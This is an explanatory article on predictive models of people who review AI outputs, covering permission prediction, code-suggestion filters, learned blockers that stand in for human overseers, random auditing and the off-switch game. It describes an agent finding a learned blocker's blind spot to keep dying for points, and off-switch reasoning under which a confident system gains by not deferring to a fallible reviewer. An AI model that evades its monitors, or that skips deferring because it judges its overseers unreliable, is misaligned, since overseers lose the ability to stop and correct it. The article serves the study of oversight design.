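# Predictive models of the people who review AI outputs, and their limits

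## Reviewers, and what it means to model one

A reviewer is a person who checks the work of an AI system, and a reviewer model is a formal model of that person. For a given case, the model assigns a probability to each decision the reviewer might make: approve or reject the output, prefer one answer or another, let the system continue or take over. The designer is whoever builds the model and decides how the AI system uses it.

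Psychologists and economists studied models of human choice long before these models were applied to people who review AI outputs, and one model still in use dates from 1927 (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). The amount of reviewing has since grown. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands or clicking through websites, can ask one person for dozens or hundreds of approvals in a day, and AI companies train their models on large collections of human ratings. A designer who could predict the answers could ask fewer questions or learn more from each.

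Reviewing is one part of human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. This definition also covers developers who watch for a slow decline in a system's performance and compliance officers who can order its retraining. A reviewer has the narrower job of making a decision about one output or one proposed action.

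### Three reviewers

A programmer working with a coding assistant is one example of a reviewer. The assistant edits files and runs commands on the programmer's machine, and it asks for permission before some of these actions. A system defers to a reviewer when it submits an action to them and abides by their decision. Reviewers vary a good deal in how much thought they give these decisions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). Most said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher because these are self-reports.

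In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI systems on people's judgements instead of a hand-written goal, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Raters often disagree. Kaufmann and colleagues cite one project on text summaries in which the researchers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and another project in which screened raters agreed about as often.

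The third reviewer watches an agent carry out a web task they have given it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people over 400 such tasks and noted every step at which the person took over. People stepped in to fix mistakes, to get past pages the agent could not handle, and to impose preferences they had never stated. Some, for example, specified a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing the wrong one.

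The programmer decides before the action, the web user during it and the rater afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call supervision before or during an action "control" and supervision after it "oversight". The timing determines the consequences of a bad prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that the programmer would approve, a harmful command may run. If it mispredicts raters' judgments, the error has no immediate effect but enters the training of the next system.

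### Notation

The same notation covers all three cases. The state s is the actual situation, a is the action the AI system proposes (or the output it offers), o is what the reviewer observes of s and a, and y is the reviewer's decision.

| Reviewer | State s | Action a | Observation o | Decision y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | The files, accounts and machines a command would affect | The command | The permission prompt, as far as the programmer reads it | Approve or reject |
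| Rater | The question and the facts that bear on it | The two answers on offer | Both answers, plus anything the rater looks up | Prefer one or the other |
| Web user | The website, and the task as the user means it | The next click or entry | The page on screen and the agent's earlier steps | Let it go on, or take over |

A reviewer model gives p(y | o, a, reviewer), the probability of decision y given the observation o, the action a and whatever the designer knows about this reviewer.

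The state s does not appear in that expression because it can affect the decision only through o, what reaches the reviewer. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one practitioner who had approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. The command's true effect could not have influenced the approval, because the practitioner did not know what it would be. Designers, however, rarely have o itself. Guo and colleagues write their model in nearly the same form, as the probability that the user intervenes given an observation, a proposed action and the history of the task, but their observation is the agent's input, which consists of a screenshot and the page's underlying structure. The user may have been looking at one corner of the screen, or at a phone. A belief model is an attempt to fill that gap by describing what a reviewer takes to have happened, given the part he or she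 observed.

The term "reviewer" matters because people differ. If raters were interchangeable and each picked the more popular answer with probability 0.84, two of them would agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73 of the time, which is roughly the rate above. A model without information about the individual rater could then predict at most about 84% of such choices. To do better, it would need the person's past decisions, or at least their type. Guo and colleagues sort their users into four types, from people who almost never step in to people who step in late and keep control.

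The possible values of the decision y depend on what the interface offers. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the options in current products. Some have only "allow" and "deny", some add intermediate levels such as a warning, and some let the reviewer attach comments or changes to an approval. With only two buttons, a rejection is hard to interpret, because y is the same whether the reviewer rejects a single action or the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools separate these two kinds of rejection.

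### Three uses of a reviewer model

Designers can use such a model to predict the decision, so that the system asks less often. Guo and colleagues built their model into a browser extension that prompts the user only at steps where the model predicts the user is likely to intervene. *Hedwig* (2026) does something similar for programmers, using a classifier trained on a developer's past interactions with a coding agent to help decide when the agent checks in.

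A model can also stand in for the reviewer. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data they would let an assistant share in various situations, and trained a model to make such decisions on a user's behalf. It matched the users' own answers 85.1% of the time, and 66.9% of the time when it had none of the user's earlier decisions. Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback stand in for raters in the same way. They learn from a limited set of human comparisons and then score the many outputs that no rater will see. Forecasting a reviewer's answer can also amount to standing in for the reviewer, as when an agent skips a question because it expects a yes.

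The most ambitious use of a reviewer model is to correct the reviewer's feedback by inferring what he or she would have wanted if better informed. Kaufmann and colleagues recount an experiment in which an agent learned behaviour that looked good only from the raters' camera angle. The raters answered honestly, and a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have reproduced the mistake. To correct the ratings, a designer would have to infer from them what the raters were trying to reward, then work out how they would have rated the same behaviour from another angle. In the notation, this means replacing o with a fuller observation and computing the decision again. The designer must know what the raters saw and have a model that stays accurate for observations no rater ever had. Forecasting a reviewer's decisions, or standing in for the reviewer, requires less than this when new cases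 resemble the old ones.

### Predicting a reviewer and judging an action

A reviewer may approve an action that the task did not authorise, so predicting approval is not enough to establish that an action is right. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task they had assigned. One group set rules in advance and could choose to have the assistant ask each time. In that group, 148 of the overreaching actions went through, 133 of them because the participant approved the action when asked. An accurate reviewer model would have predicted those 133 approvals, while an accurate model of what the task authorised would have refused every one. The participants were not necessarily all mistaken, since a person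 can be content with something he or she never requested. For this reason, Yan treats what a user prefers and what the task authorises as separate questions.

Unlike a predictive model of a reviewer, an AI judge assesses actions by its own criteria, regardless of what a particular reviewer would have decided. The AI company Anthropic has built one into its coding assistant, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks proposed actions against more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company, and then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic calls it "a substitute for a human approver", which fairly describes its place in the system, but the classifier does not predict what the human would say.

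A later test shows how much predicting a reviewer's decisions can differ from judging danger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers stopped it in 143 cases and the classifier in 937. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These figures imply that classifier and tester reached the same decision in 247 cases, or 23%. The classifier was far better than the testers at judging danger, but it would have been a very poor model of them, since always predicting "approve" would have been right 86% of the time. The difference between the two tasks does not depend on the exact numbers, which come from a company testing its own product with testers who were not working in their own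 code. Classifier and tester would agree much more often on routine commands, because both would approve nearly all of them.

Reviewers also have their own picture of the AI, which is easy to confuse with a reviewer model because both are models involving the same two parties. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% believed they fully understood what their coding agents do. Almost half of the interviewees, who were questioned at more length, described a partial understanding or none, and one reported understanding only the output and what could be observed. This picture influences the reviewer's decision, so a designer may want to include it in the reviewer model as one of the things the model describes.

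### The noisy-rational rule

The most common reviewer model assumes that people tend to choose what seems better to them and sometimes slip. It is called noisy-rational, or Boltzmann-rational. Let u(approve) be how good it seems to the reviewer to let the action go ahead, and u(reject) how good it seems to stop it. The rule makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(beta × utility), where beta is a number from zero upwards that sets how reliably the reviewer picks the better option. With two options this reduces to

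P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × utility difference))

where the utility difference is u(approve) − u(reject). If the difference is 2 and beta is 1, then exp(−2) is about 0.135 and the probability of approval is 1/1.135, or 0.88. Raise beta to 3 and it becomes 0.998. With beta at 0 the difference drops out and approval has probability 0.5, whatever the action. If the difference is −2, so that the action seems worse than stopping it, a reviewer with a beta of 1 still approves 12% of the time.

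The formula can be derived exactly by assuming that the reviewer perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment, where the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) showed that many kinds of feedback besides approvals fit the same form once the designer specifies what the person was choosing among. For instance, a user who halts an agent has chosen to leave the task as it stands rather than let the agent finish it.

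Beta matters most when a designer infers preferences from decisions. Suppose an action is either better than stopping by 1 or worse by 1, and the reviewer approves it. With beta at 1, the approval is 2.7 times as likely if the action is better. With beta at 5, it is 148 times as likely, so the designer would treat a single careless click as near-proof that the action is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating beta is particularly harmful to this kind of inference.

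Beta is also hard to measure because it is not identifiable from approvals alone, meaning that no amount of approval data would determine it uniquely. Only the product of beta and the utility difference enters the formula, so a beta of 1 with a difference of 2 and a beta of 2 with a difference of 1 both give a probability of 0.88. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a designer needs some calibration cases with known utilities to separate the two.

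Misspecification is a mismatch between the form a model assumes and the way the reviewer decides. Under the noisy-rational rule, a reviewer who pays no attention chooses at random, but the inattentive programmers in the survey approve by default. The rule can reproduce the 86% of testers who let the dangerous command through only by assuming that they preferred running it to stopping it. It is more likely that many of them did not read it. A process model, which tries to describe the steps a reviewer takes to reach a decision, could include the possibility that the reviewer does not read the command.

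A base rate is how often a decision occurs overall, before anything about the case is known. In the data that Guo and colleagues used to train and test their model, users intervened at about one step for every seven at which they did not, so a model that never predicts an intervention is 85.3% accurate but useless. Base rates also vary with the kind of request, even within a single product. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the assistant proposes.

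## What is gained by predicting approval: asking less often and standing in for the reviewer

Every question takes some of the reviewer's time, whatever the answer. A programmer who reads a suggested line of code and rejects it has lost a few seconds and perhaps their train of thought. If the tool's designer could predict the rejection, it would be better for the tool to show nothing. But a tool that hides too much will leave out suggestions the programmer would have used, so the designer needs a rule for when the chance of acceptance is high enough to show a suggestion.

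### When a suggestion is worth showing

Researchers derived such a rule in 2023 by comparing the programmer's expected time with and without the suggestion. Writing the code by hand takes a time w. A suggestion brings a delay while the tool produces it (the latency, l) and then the time the programmer needs to read and judge it (the verification time, v). With probability p the programmer accepts the suggestion and spends a time e editing it. Otherwise the programmer writes the code by hand after all. On average, the suggestion saves time when

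l + v + p × e + (1 − p) × w < w

which rearranges to

p > (v + l) / (w − e)

The fraction divides the time each suggestion takes by the time saved by editing an accepted suggestion instead of writing the code by hand.

Suppose verification takes 3 seconds, latency 1 second, writing by hand 20 seconds and editing 4 seconds. The threshold probability of acceptance is then (3 + 1) / (20 − 4), or 0.25. At that probability, the expected time with the suggestion is 4 + 1 + 15 = 20 seconds, the same as without it. The expected time falls to 16 seconds at a probability of 0.5 and rises to 22.4 seconds at 0.1.

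The tool should show some suggestions that the programmer will probably reject, because an accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds overall and a rejected one wastes only 4. Short suggestions need a much higher chance of acceptance. If the code takes 5 seconds to type and the suggestion needs no editing, it is worth showing only when the probability of acceptance is above 4/5. If editing a suggestion takes almost as long as writing the code from scratch, it isn't worth showing even when the programmer is certain to accept it.

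The derivation assumes that a programmer who rejects a suggestion takes as long to write the code as one who never saw it. But a wrong suggestion may distract the programmer or give them an idea. The rule also counts only time, so it treats an accepted suggestion with a hidden bug as a success unless the programmer finds the bug while editing.

The researchers tested their method on past records from 535 programmers, covering about 168,000 suggestions. They used two models in sequence. The first estimated the chance of acceptance from the programmer's code alone, before the tool had generated a suggestion, and the second also considered the suggestion itself. The first model can save the computation needed to generate a suggestion as well as the programmer's time. The method could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, or about 42,000, and the programmers had rejected 95% of these. They had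 accepted the other 2,100 or so. With the times in the example above, each hidden suggestion would have saved 3.2 seconds on average (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 12 = 3.2).

The researchers predicted verification time much less accurately. Their model accounted for 13% of the variation in how long programmers took (R squared of 0.13). A designer can therefore estimate p for a particular suggestion but has little idea of the threshold to compare it with. If verification takes 8 seconds instead of 3, the threshold in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.56. Verification time may be hard to predict partly because it depends on what the programmer is thinking about, which the tool cannot observe. Designers tend to fall back on one threshold for all suggestions.

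### Filters in working tools

Although this was early work, one commercial tool seems to have already had a simpler filter. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how a programmer examined GitHub's Copilot in 2022 and found a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed no suggestion when the model's score fell below 15%. Nobody outside the company knew for certain what the score measured, but the obvious guess is the probability that the user would accept the suggestion.

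Cursor, a competing code editor, dropped the separate filter and trained the suggestion model itself to show nothing when acceptance is unlikely. In Jain's simplified account, the model receives a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it and 0 when it shows nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. These rewards are the times from the worked example divided by 16, since an accepted suggestion there saved 12 seconds and a rejected one wasted 4.

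According to Jain, the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and users accept them at a rate 28% higher than before. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users must have accepted roughly as many suggestions in total as before, and nearly all the missing suggestions were ones they would have rejected. A good filter should do this, but the figures are the company's own, and Jain does not explain how the company made the comparison.

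The rewards Cursor actually uses also depend on the size of the suggestion. The display rule shows why size matters, since a short suggestion can have an excellent chance of acceptance and still save almost nothing. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a heavy focus on acceptance rates could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts how many of the accepted characters the programmer keeps. (Using acceptance as a reward causes other problems too, because the system can then learn to win acceptance by other means than being useful.)

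A filter can also work without looking at any code. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) trained a model on signals such as typing speed, pauses and how often the developer pressed "undo". The training data covered 2,318 suggestions, of which developers had accepted 426 (18.4%). They set the threshold low, at 0.1, so the filter would seldom hide a good suggestion. Over four months of ordinary use in a research centre, the filter cut requests to the language model by about 35%, and the acceptance rate rose to 34.2%.

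Filtering alone cannot account for a rise of that size. Before the change, developers accepted about 18 of every 100 suggestions. The filter removed 35 of every 100, and even if developers would have rejected all of those, the acceptance rate among the remaining 65 would have been about 28%. Perhaps the filter postponed some suggestions until developers were readier for them, as Al Awad and colleagues hoped. The developers or their work may also have changed between the two periods. Only nine people used the tool actively, and the study compared only the periods before and after the change, so the data cannot separate these explanations.

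*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) used much larger records from a company's code editor. Its model predicted whether a developer would accept a suggestion before the tool displayed it, and was right 97.3% of the time on the original data. Because one outcome is much more common in those data, a better guide is the model's 92.2% accuracy on a balanced set, where guessing would presumably score about 50%. The two most useful inputs were the editor version and the share of past suggestions the developer had accepted, neither of which describes the suggestion itself.

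### Predicting permission decisions

When an AI agent asks for access to personal data, a wrong prediction can do more than waste a few seconds. Nobody can take back a passport number once an assistant has sent it to the wrong service. But an assistant that asks about every item of data soon becomes tiresome to use. Wu and colleagues built their permission model for this situation.

Their data came from imagined scenarios. Participants pretended to train a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data, in areas such as travel, health and finance. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need. For each item, participants could always share it, share it this once, refuse this once or never share it. The answers had no real consequences, although the researchers asked about privacy at the start to make participants think about it.

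Wu and colleagues trained the model only on the "always" and "never" answers. After dropping people who had given few of these, they had 7,563 decisions from 181 participants. "Always" and "never" made up less than half of the answers in the study, and in the rest participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The reported accuracy therefore applies to decisions that people were willing to turn into a standing rule, which are probably easier to predict than the others.

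The model draws on two kinds of evidence. A language model reads a description of the user, including age range, education, gender, how often they work with AI, how much they trust it and how much they value privacy, along with their past decisions and the task, tool and type of data in each. Collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films, finds people who have given similar answers in the past and predicts that they will continue to do so. Wu and colleagues add the more confident of these predictions to the language model's instructions. Combining the two methods improved accuracy only slightly, to 85.1%, compared with 84.4% for the language model alone and 83.3% for collaborative filtering alone.

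Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a model that always predicted "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of the user's own decisions, the researchers' model was right slightly less often, at 66.9%. But always predicting "allow" would share every item that people wanted to withhold, while the researchers' model shared about 31% of them without the user's history and 15% with the full history. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts a needless refusal and an unwanted disclosure as the same mistake.

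### Why a few past decisions help so much

When the model had the user's answers to one to four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose from 66.9% to 77.7%. Using the full history of 4 to 16 tasks added only about 7 more points, because there is more variation between people than within one person.

In an invented example, half of all users approve 95% of requests and the other half approve 25%. A designer who cannot tell the two groups apart does best by predicting "approve" for a new user, which is right 60% of the time. After seeing one decision, the designer can predict that the user's next decision will be the same. This is right with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 for a user in the first group and 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625 for a user in the second, so average accuracy rises to 76.5%. Knowing for certain which group the user belonged to would raise it only to 85%, because users sometimes depart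 from their habits, so most of the possible gain comes from the first decision.

Past decisions are less useful for prediction when the user has no single habit. Wu and colleagues describe one participant who generally shared data about travel, health and the home but refused for shopping, finance and social life. Their model predicted this person's decisions correctly 49% of the time because it carried over decisions from one group of topics to the other. Average accuracy was 69.7% for the fifth of users it predicted worst and 97.6% for the fifth it predicted best.

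Accuracy also varied with the kind of data. The model was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, which nearly everyone was happy to share, but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where people disagreed. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals, the safer kind of mistake. Still, the questions it answered most reliably were often ones where a wrong answer would have done little harm.

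### Deciding which questions to keep

One remedy is to automate requests only when the model is confident. When Wu and colleagues did this, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the model decided only 25.9% of requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259 and get about 15 of them wrong, and the user would still have to answer the other 741. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. This may be because the combined model's confidence score is the language model's rating of its own answer.

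Whether 94.4% accuracy is good enough depends on how bad a mistake is compared with asking the user. Since 5.6% of automatic answers would be wrong, skipping the question is worthwhile on average if a mistake is less than about 18 times as bad as a question. That may well be true for a film preference, but it almost certainly isn't for a bank account number, where the designer would want to keep asking even when the model is confident.

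A designer can also ask about part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, consider decisions that combine several separate judgements, such as a referee's views on a paper's originality, evidence and clarity. An AI system scores every aspect cheaply, and a person scores only a few. Under a simple linear model, they find that the value of asking a person about an aspect is

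b² × (variance of the person's score that the AI's score cannot predict)

where b is how strongly that unpredictable part affects the final outcome. If the AI always rates clarity exactly one point higher than people do, asking about clarity is worth nothing, because the designer can simply subtract the point. If people's views on originality vary widely and the AI gives nearly every paper the same score, asking is valuable, provided that originality influences the outcome. The size of the disagreement between person and AI is therefore a poor guide to when to ask.

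Tan and colleagues tried this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with each review divided into ten aspects. Three human judgements, chosen by their rule, predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as all ten. They used a language model to extract the aspect scores from existing reviews instead of consulting referees, and a referee who has decided to reject a paper may well sound negative about every aspect of it. Tan and colleagues expect their error figures to be too low for this reason. The rule also picked the same three aspects for every paper, so choosing afresh for each paper gained nothing on these data.

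### A blocker trained on one person's interventions

All of these systems leave some questions to the person, but in *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) replaced the reviewer altogether after a few hours. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and seeing which ones earn rewards. Such an agent normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it, and in the real world some mistakes are unacceptable even once. A person could block the dangerous actions, but nobody can watch an agent for the tens of millions of steps its training may take.

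The researchers used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. They chose outcomes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the person watching needed no skill at the game.

One of the researchers watched every frame for about four and a half hours as a new agent began to play at reduced speed. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person blocked the action, the game received a safe one instead, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded each screen, the agent's proposed action and whether the person blocked it. They then paused the game and trained a neural network, the blocker, to predict the person's decision from the screen and the action.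 The blocker would stop any action that scored above a threshold, which they set low because stopping a safe action was much less serious than missing a dangerous one. The blocker then took over from the person and supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. Without supervision, agents caused more than ten thousand in each game. The Pong blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, the final version of the blocker reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a factor of 50, but did not eliminate them.

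The blocker had to stay in place permanently. For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but had no blocker. These agents caused fewer catastrophes over time but never stopped completely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it no longer received the penalty, so it gradually forgot to stay out and had to repeat the mistake to relearn.

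### Why the blocker failed in Road Runner

An earlier version of the Road Runner blocker did much worse. In this game an agent can gain points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after about 16 million frames the agent began running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the Coyote to kill it. Its death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. According to the researchers, the blocker failed to detect the danger there because the top of the screen looked different from the positions in its training data.

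Standard tests would not have revealed the weakness, because they use cases from the same period as the training data. If, as a hypothetical example, the blocker were wrong only when Road Runner was at the top of the screen, and one labelled frame in 5,000 showed him there, it would be right 99.98% of the time on frames held back from training. But once the agent had learned that dying there earns points, it would go there in game after game, and the blocker would keep repeating its error. The agent needs no information about the blocker to find such errors. It tries actions partly at random and repeats whatever earns points, which amounts to a search for the blocker's errors.

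Some of the blocker's failures came from mistakes in the person's labels, not from unfamiliar situations. Saunders and colleagues rechecked the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting the labels, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A model trained to imitate a reviewer also learns the reviewer's mistakes, and here a small number of them seem to have had a large effect.

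The obvious solution is to have the person label more, but this quickly becomes expensive. Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

time per label × observations per catastrophe × number of catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and the agent approached the forbidden zone about once in 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about four and a half hours. The agent approached the zone this often because it was untrained. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would approach it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A better-behaved agent gives the person fewer chances to show what he or she would block.

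Choosing a more informative agent to supervise can reduce the amount of human labelling needed. Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, collected labels while supervising an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its surroundings. Their test was a small grid world where stepping into water was the catastrophe. After 1,000 labelled steps, their blocker's decisions matched the person's 89% of the time, compared with 78% for a blocker trained on an ordinary trial-and-error agent.

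The blocker built by Prakash and colleagues improved on the other one mainly by raising fewer false alarms. It caught a slightly smaller share of the dangerous actions, which matters more for a device meant to prevent every catastrophe. Averaged over the four amounts of training data they tried, it caught 98% and the other blocker caught 98.5%, although they write that theirs caught a larger share on average.

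### Consulting the reviewer at random

The labels for the Road Runner blocker all came from the start of training. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the labeller back for more rounds as the agent changes. An older proposal, the "human in the counterfactual loop", keeps the reviewer involved throughout but consults them very rarely.

Each time the system needs a decision, there is a small probability, such as 1 in 100,000, that it sends the case to the reviewer, along with whatever background the reviewer needs. Whether or not it consults the reviewer, the system predicts what the reviewer would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. The reviewer's answer may arrive long after the action. It shows whether the prediction was right and helps improve later ones.

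Cases drawn at random resemble the ones the system is dealing with now. If the agent's behaviour changes, the sample changes too, even if no one has noticed the change. With the failed Road Runner blocker, the agent died 0.002 times per frame. If the researchers had continued to check one frame in 100 at random, a fatal frame would have come up about once every 50,000 frames, and they would have discovered the problem long before the end of training. The checks would not have prevented the deaths in the meantime, about 100 for each one that appeared in the sample.

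Random checks also cover cases in which the model is confident but wrong. A system that consults the user only when its confidence is low collects no evidence about these mistakes. Display filters have the same problem, because programmers can't accept or reject suggestions they never see. A designer can address this by showing a random sample of the suggestions the filter would hide. Suppose a filter would hide 40,000 suggestions and the tool shows a random 400 of them. If programmers accept 20 of the 400, the designer can estimate that the filter would hide about 2,000 useful suggestions. The sample must be random because suggestions chosen another way, such as those programmers had complained about missing, would not represent the rest.

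The system should also be unable to predict which cases will be drawn for the reviewer. Otherwise, its predictions could be accurate for those cases and poor everywhere else, and the checks would not reveal it. With an unpredictable draw, the system has to make the same prediction for a case whether or not the reviewer will see it, so the checks give an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the reviewer agrees with all of 300 randomly chosen predictions, the designer can be 95% confident that the system is wrong in fewer than about 1% of cases of the same kind.

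Consulting the reviewer on a small random sample of decisions is weak protection against rare disasters. Suppose one decision in a million would be catastrophic and the system consults the reviewer about one in 100,000. The reviewer would then see a catastrophic decision only about once in every 100 billion decisions. To prevent such cases, the system would have to recognise them and ask before acting. Saunders and colleagues propose letting the person take a break while the agent is on familiar ground and calling them back when it approaches somewhere new. They point out that the method for deciding when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The blocker itself did not meet a similar requirement in Road Runner, although noticing that a situation is unfamiliar is easier than knowing that it is dangerous.

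If the system rarely consults the reviewer, the reviewer can also take as long as necessary over each question. Someone who answers one question a day can spend hours on it, read the background and ask colleagues. The system then learns to predict a considered judgement, whereas the display filters predict what a busy programmer does in three seconds. The proposal therefore suggests that a predicted reviewer might sometimes be better than a real one who has to decide quickly or under emotional pressure. It also describes a test, which is to record the circumstances of a set of decisions, have people deliberate about them at length afterwards, and check whether the system's predictions or the quick human decisions come closer to their conclusions.

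## How assumptions about a reviewer's rationality decide whether a system defers

A permission model predicts what a person will answer. To decide whether asking is worthwhile, a system must also estimate how often that answer will be right. If the reviewer is careless, a system that tries to serve the reviewer's interests may do better by not asking, which is a problem for designers who want people to keep the power to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game with two players and one action.

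### The off-switch game

The players are a robot and a human, here called the system and the reviewer. Let U be the value to the reviewer of the system's proposed action, compared with doing nothing, so U is negative if the action would leave the reviewer worse off. The reviewer knows U but cannot simply write it down for the system, which has only a probability for each value U might take. The system still aims for the best outcome for the reviewer.

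The system moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and waiting. If it defers, the reviewer either allows the action or switches the system off.

| System's move | Payoff if the reviewer would allow the action | Payoff if the reviewer would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | U | 0 |

"Act at once" covers both a robot that disables its off switch and a coding assistant that runs a command without asking permission. The game gives the two cases the same payoffs, although the first is much more alarming.

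A perfectly rational reviewer allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Deferring then yields U or 0, whichever is larger, so its average value is E[max(U, 0)]. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0. Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, deferring is never worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information (here, whether U is positive or negative) never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

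Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a perfect reviewer is worth 6, because the reviewer lets every good action through and stops every bad one.

### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer is right with probability p, whether the action is good or bad. A good action goes ahead with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, so deferring is worth

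0.6 × p × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − p) × 10 = 10p − 4

The expected value of deferring is 5 if the reviewer is right 90% of the time and 1 if the reviewer tosses a coin. Acting at once is worth 2, so deferring is better only if the reviewer is right more than 60% of the time.

When the possible gain and loss are the same size and the system leans towards acting, the threshold for deferring equals the system's confidence that the action is good. A system that is 99% sure of its action would defer only to a reviewer who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is very confident about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

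If each question also takes reviewer time worth 1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.6 to 0.7. When the system is 99% sure, even a perfect reviewer adds only 0.1, so asking is a net loss if the reviewer's time is worth more than that.

Most reviewers are better at one kind of case than the other. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that the best move depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the reviewer's chance of being right in each case. In the example, deferring is better than acting at once when

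4 × (share of bad actions stopped) > 6 × (share of good actions stopped)

A reviewer who approves everything stops no actions, good or bad, so asking gives the same result as not asking. A reviewer who stops 14% of bad actions, roughly the rate among the paid testers in Anthropic's trial, is worth asking as long as they stop fewer than about 9% of good ones.

Wängberg and colleagues fit human error into standard game theory by treating a reviewer who errs as a rational player who wants the opposite outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that people who make mistakes are not trying to do badly. This is a fair criticism of the psychology, but it doesn't affect the break-even calculation, which uses only how often mistakes happen.

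Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a formula for a system whose estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring over the system's best alternative is

σ² × (average slope of the approval probability) − |μ| × (probability that the reviewer overrides the system)

The slope measures how much more likely approval becomes as U rises. If approval does not depend on U, the slope is zero and deferring can only lose value, because any shutdown would happen regardless of U.

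The argument for deference therefore has three premises:

- The system is uncertain what the reviewer wants.
- The reviewer's decision carries information about it.
- The system's estimate of the reviewer's reliability is correct.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) restates much the same conditions, and adds that deference weakens if the agent is overconfident or the human irrational.

### Whether the system remains uncertain

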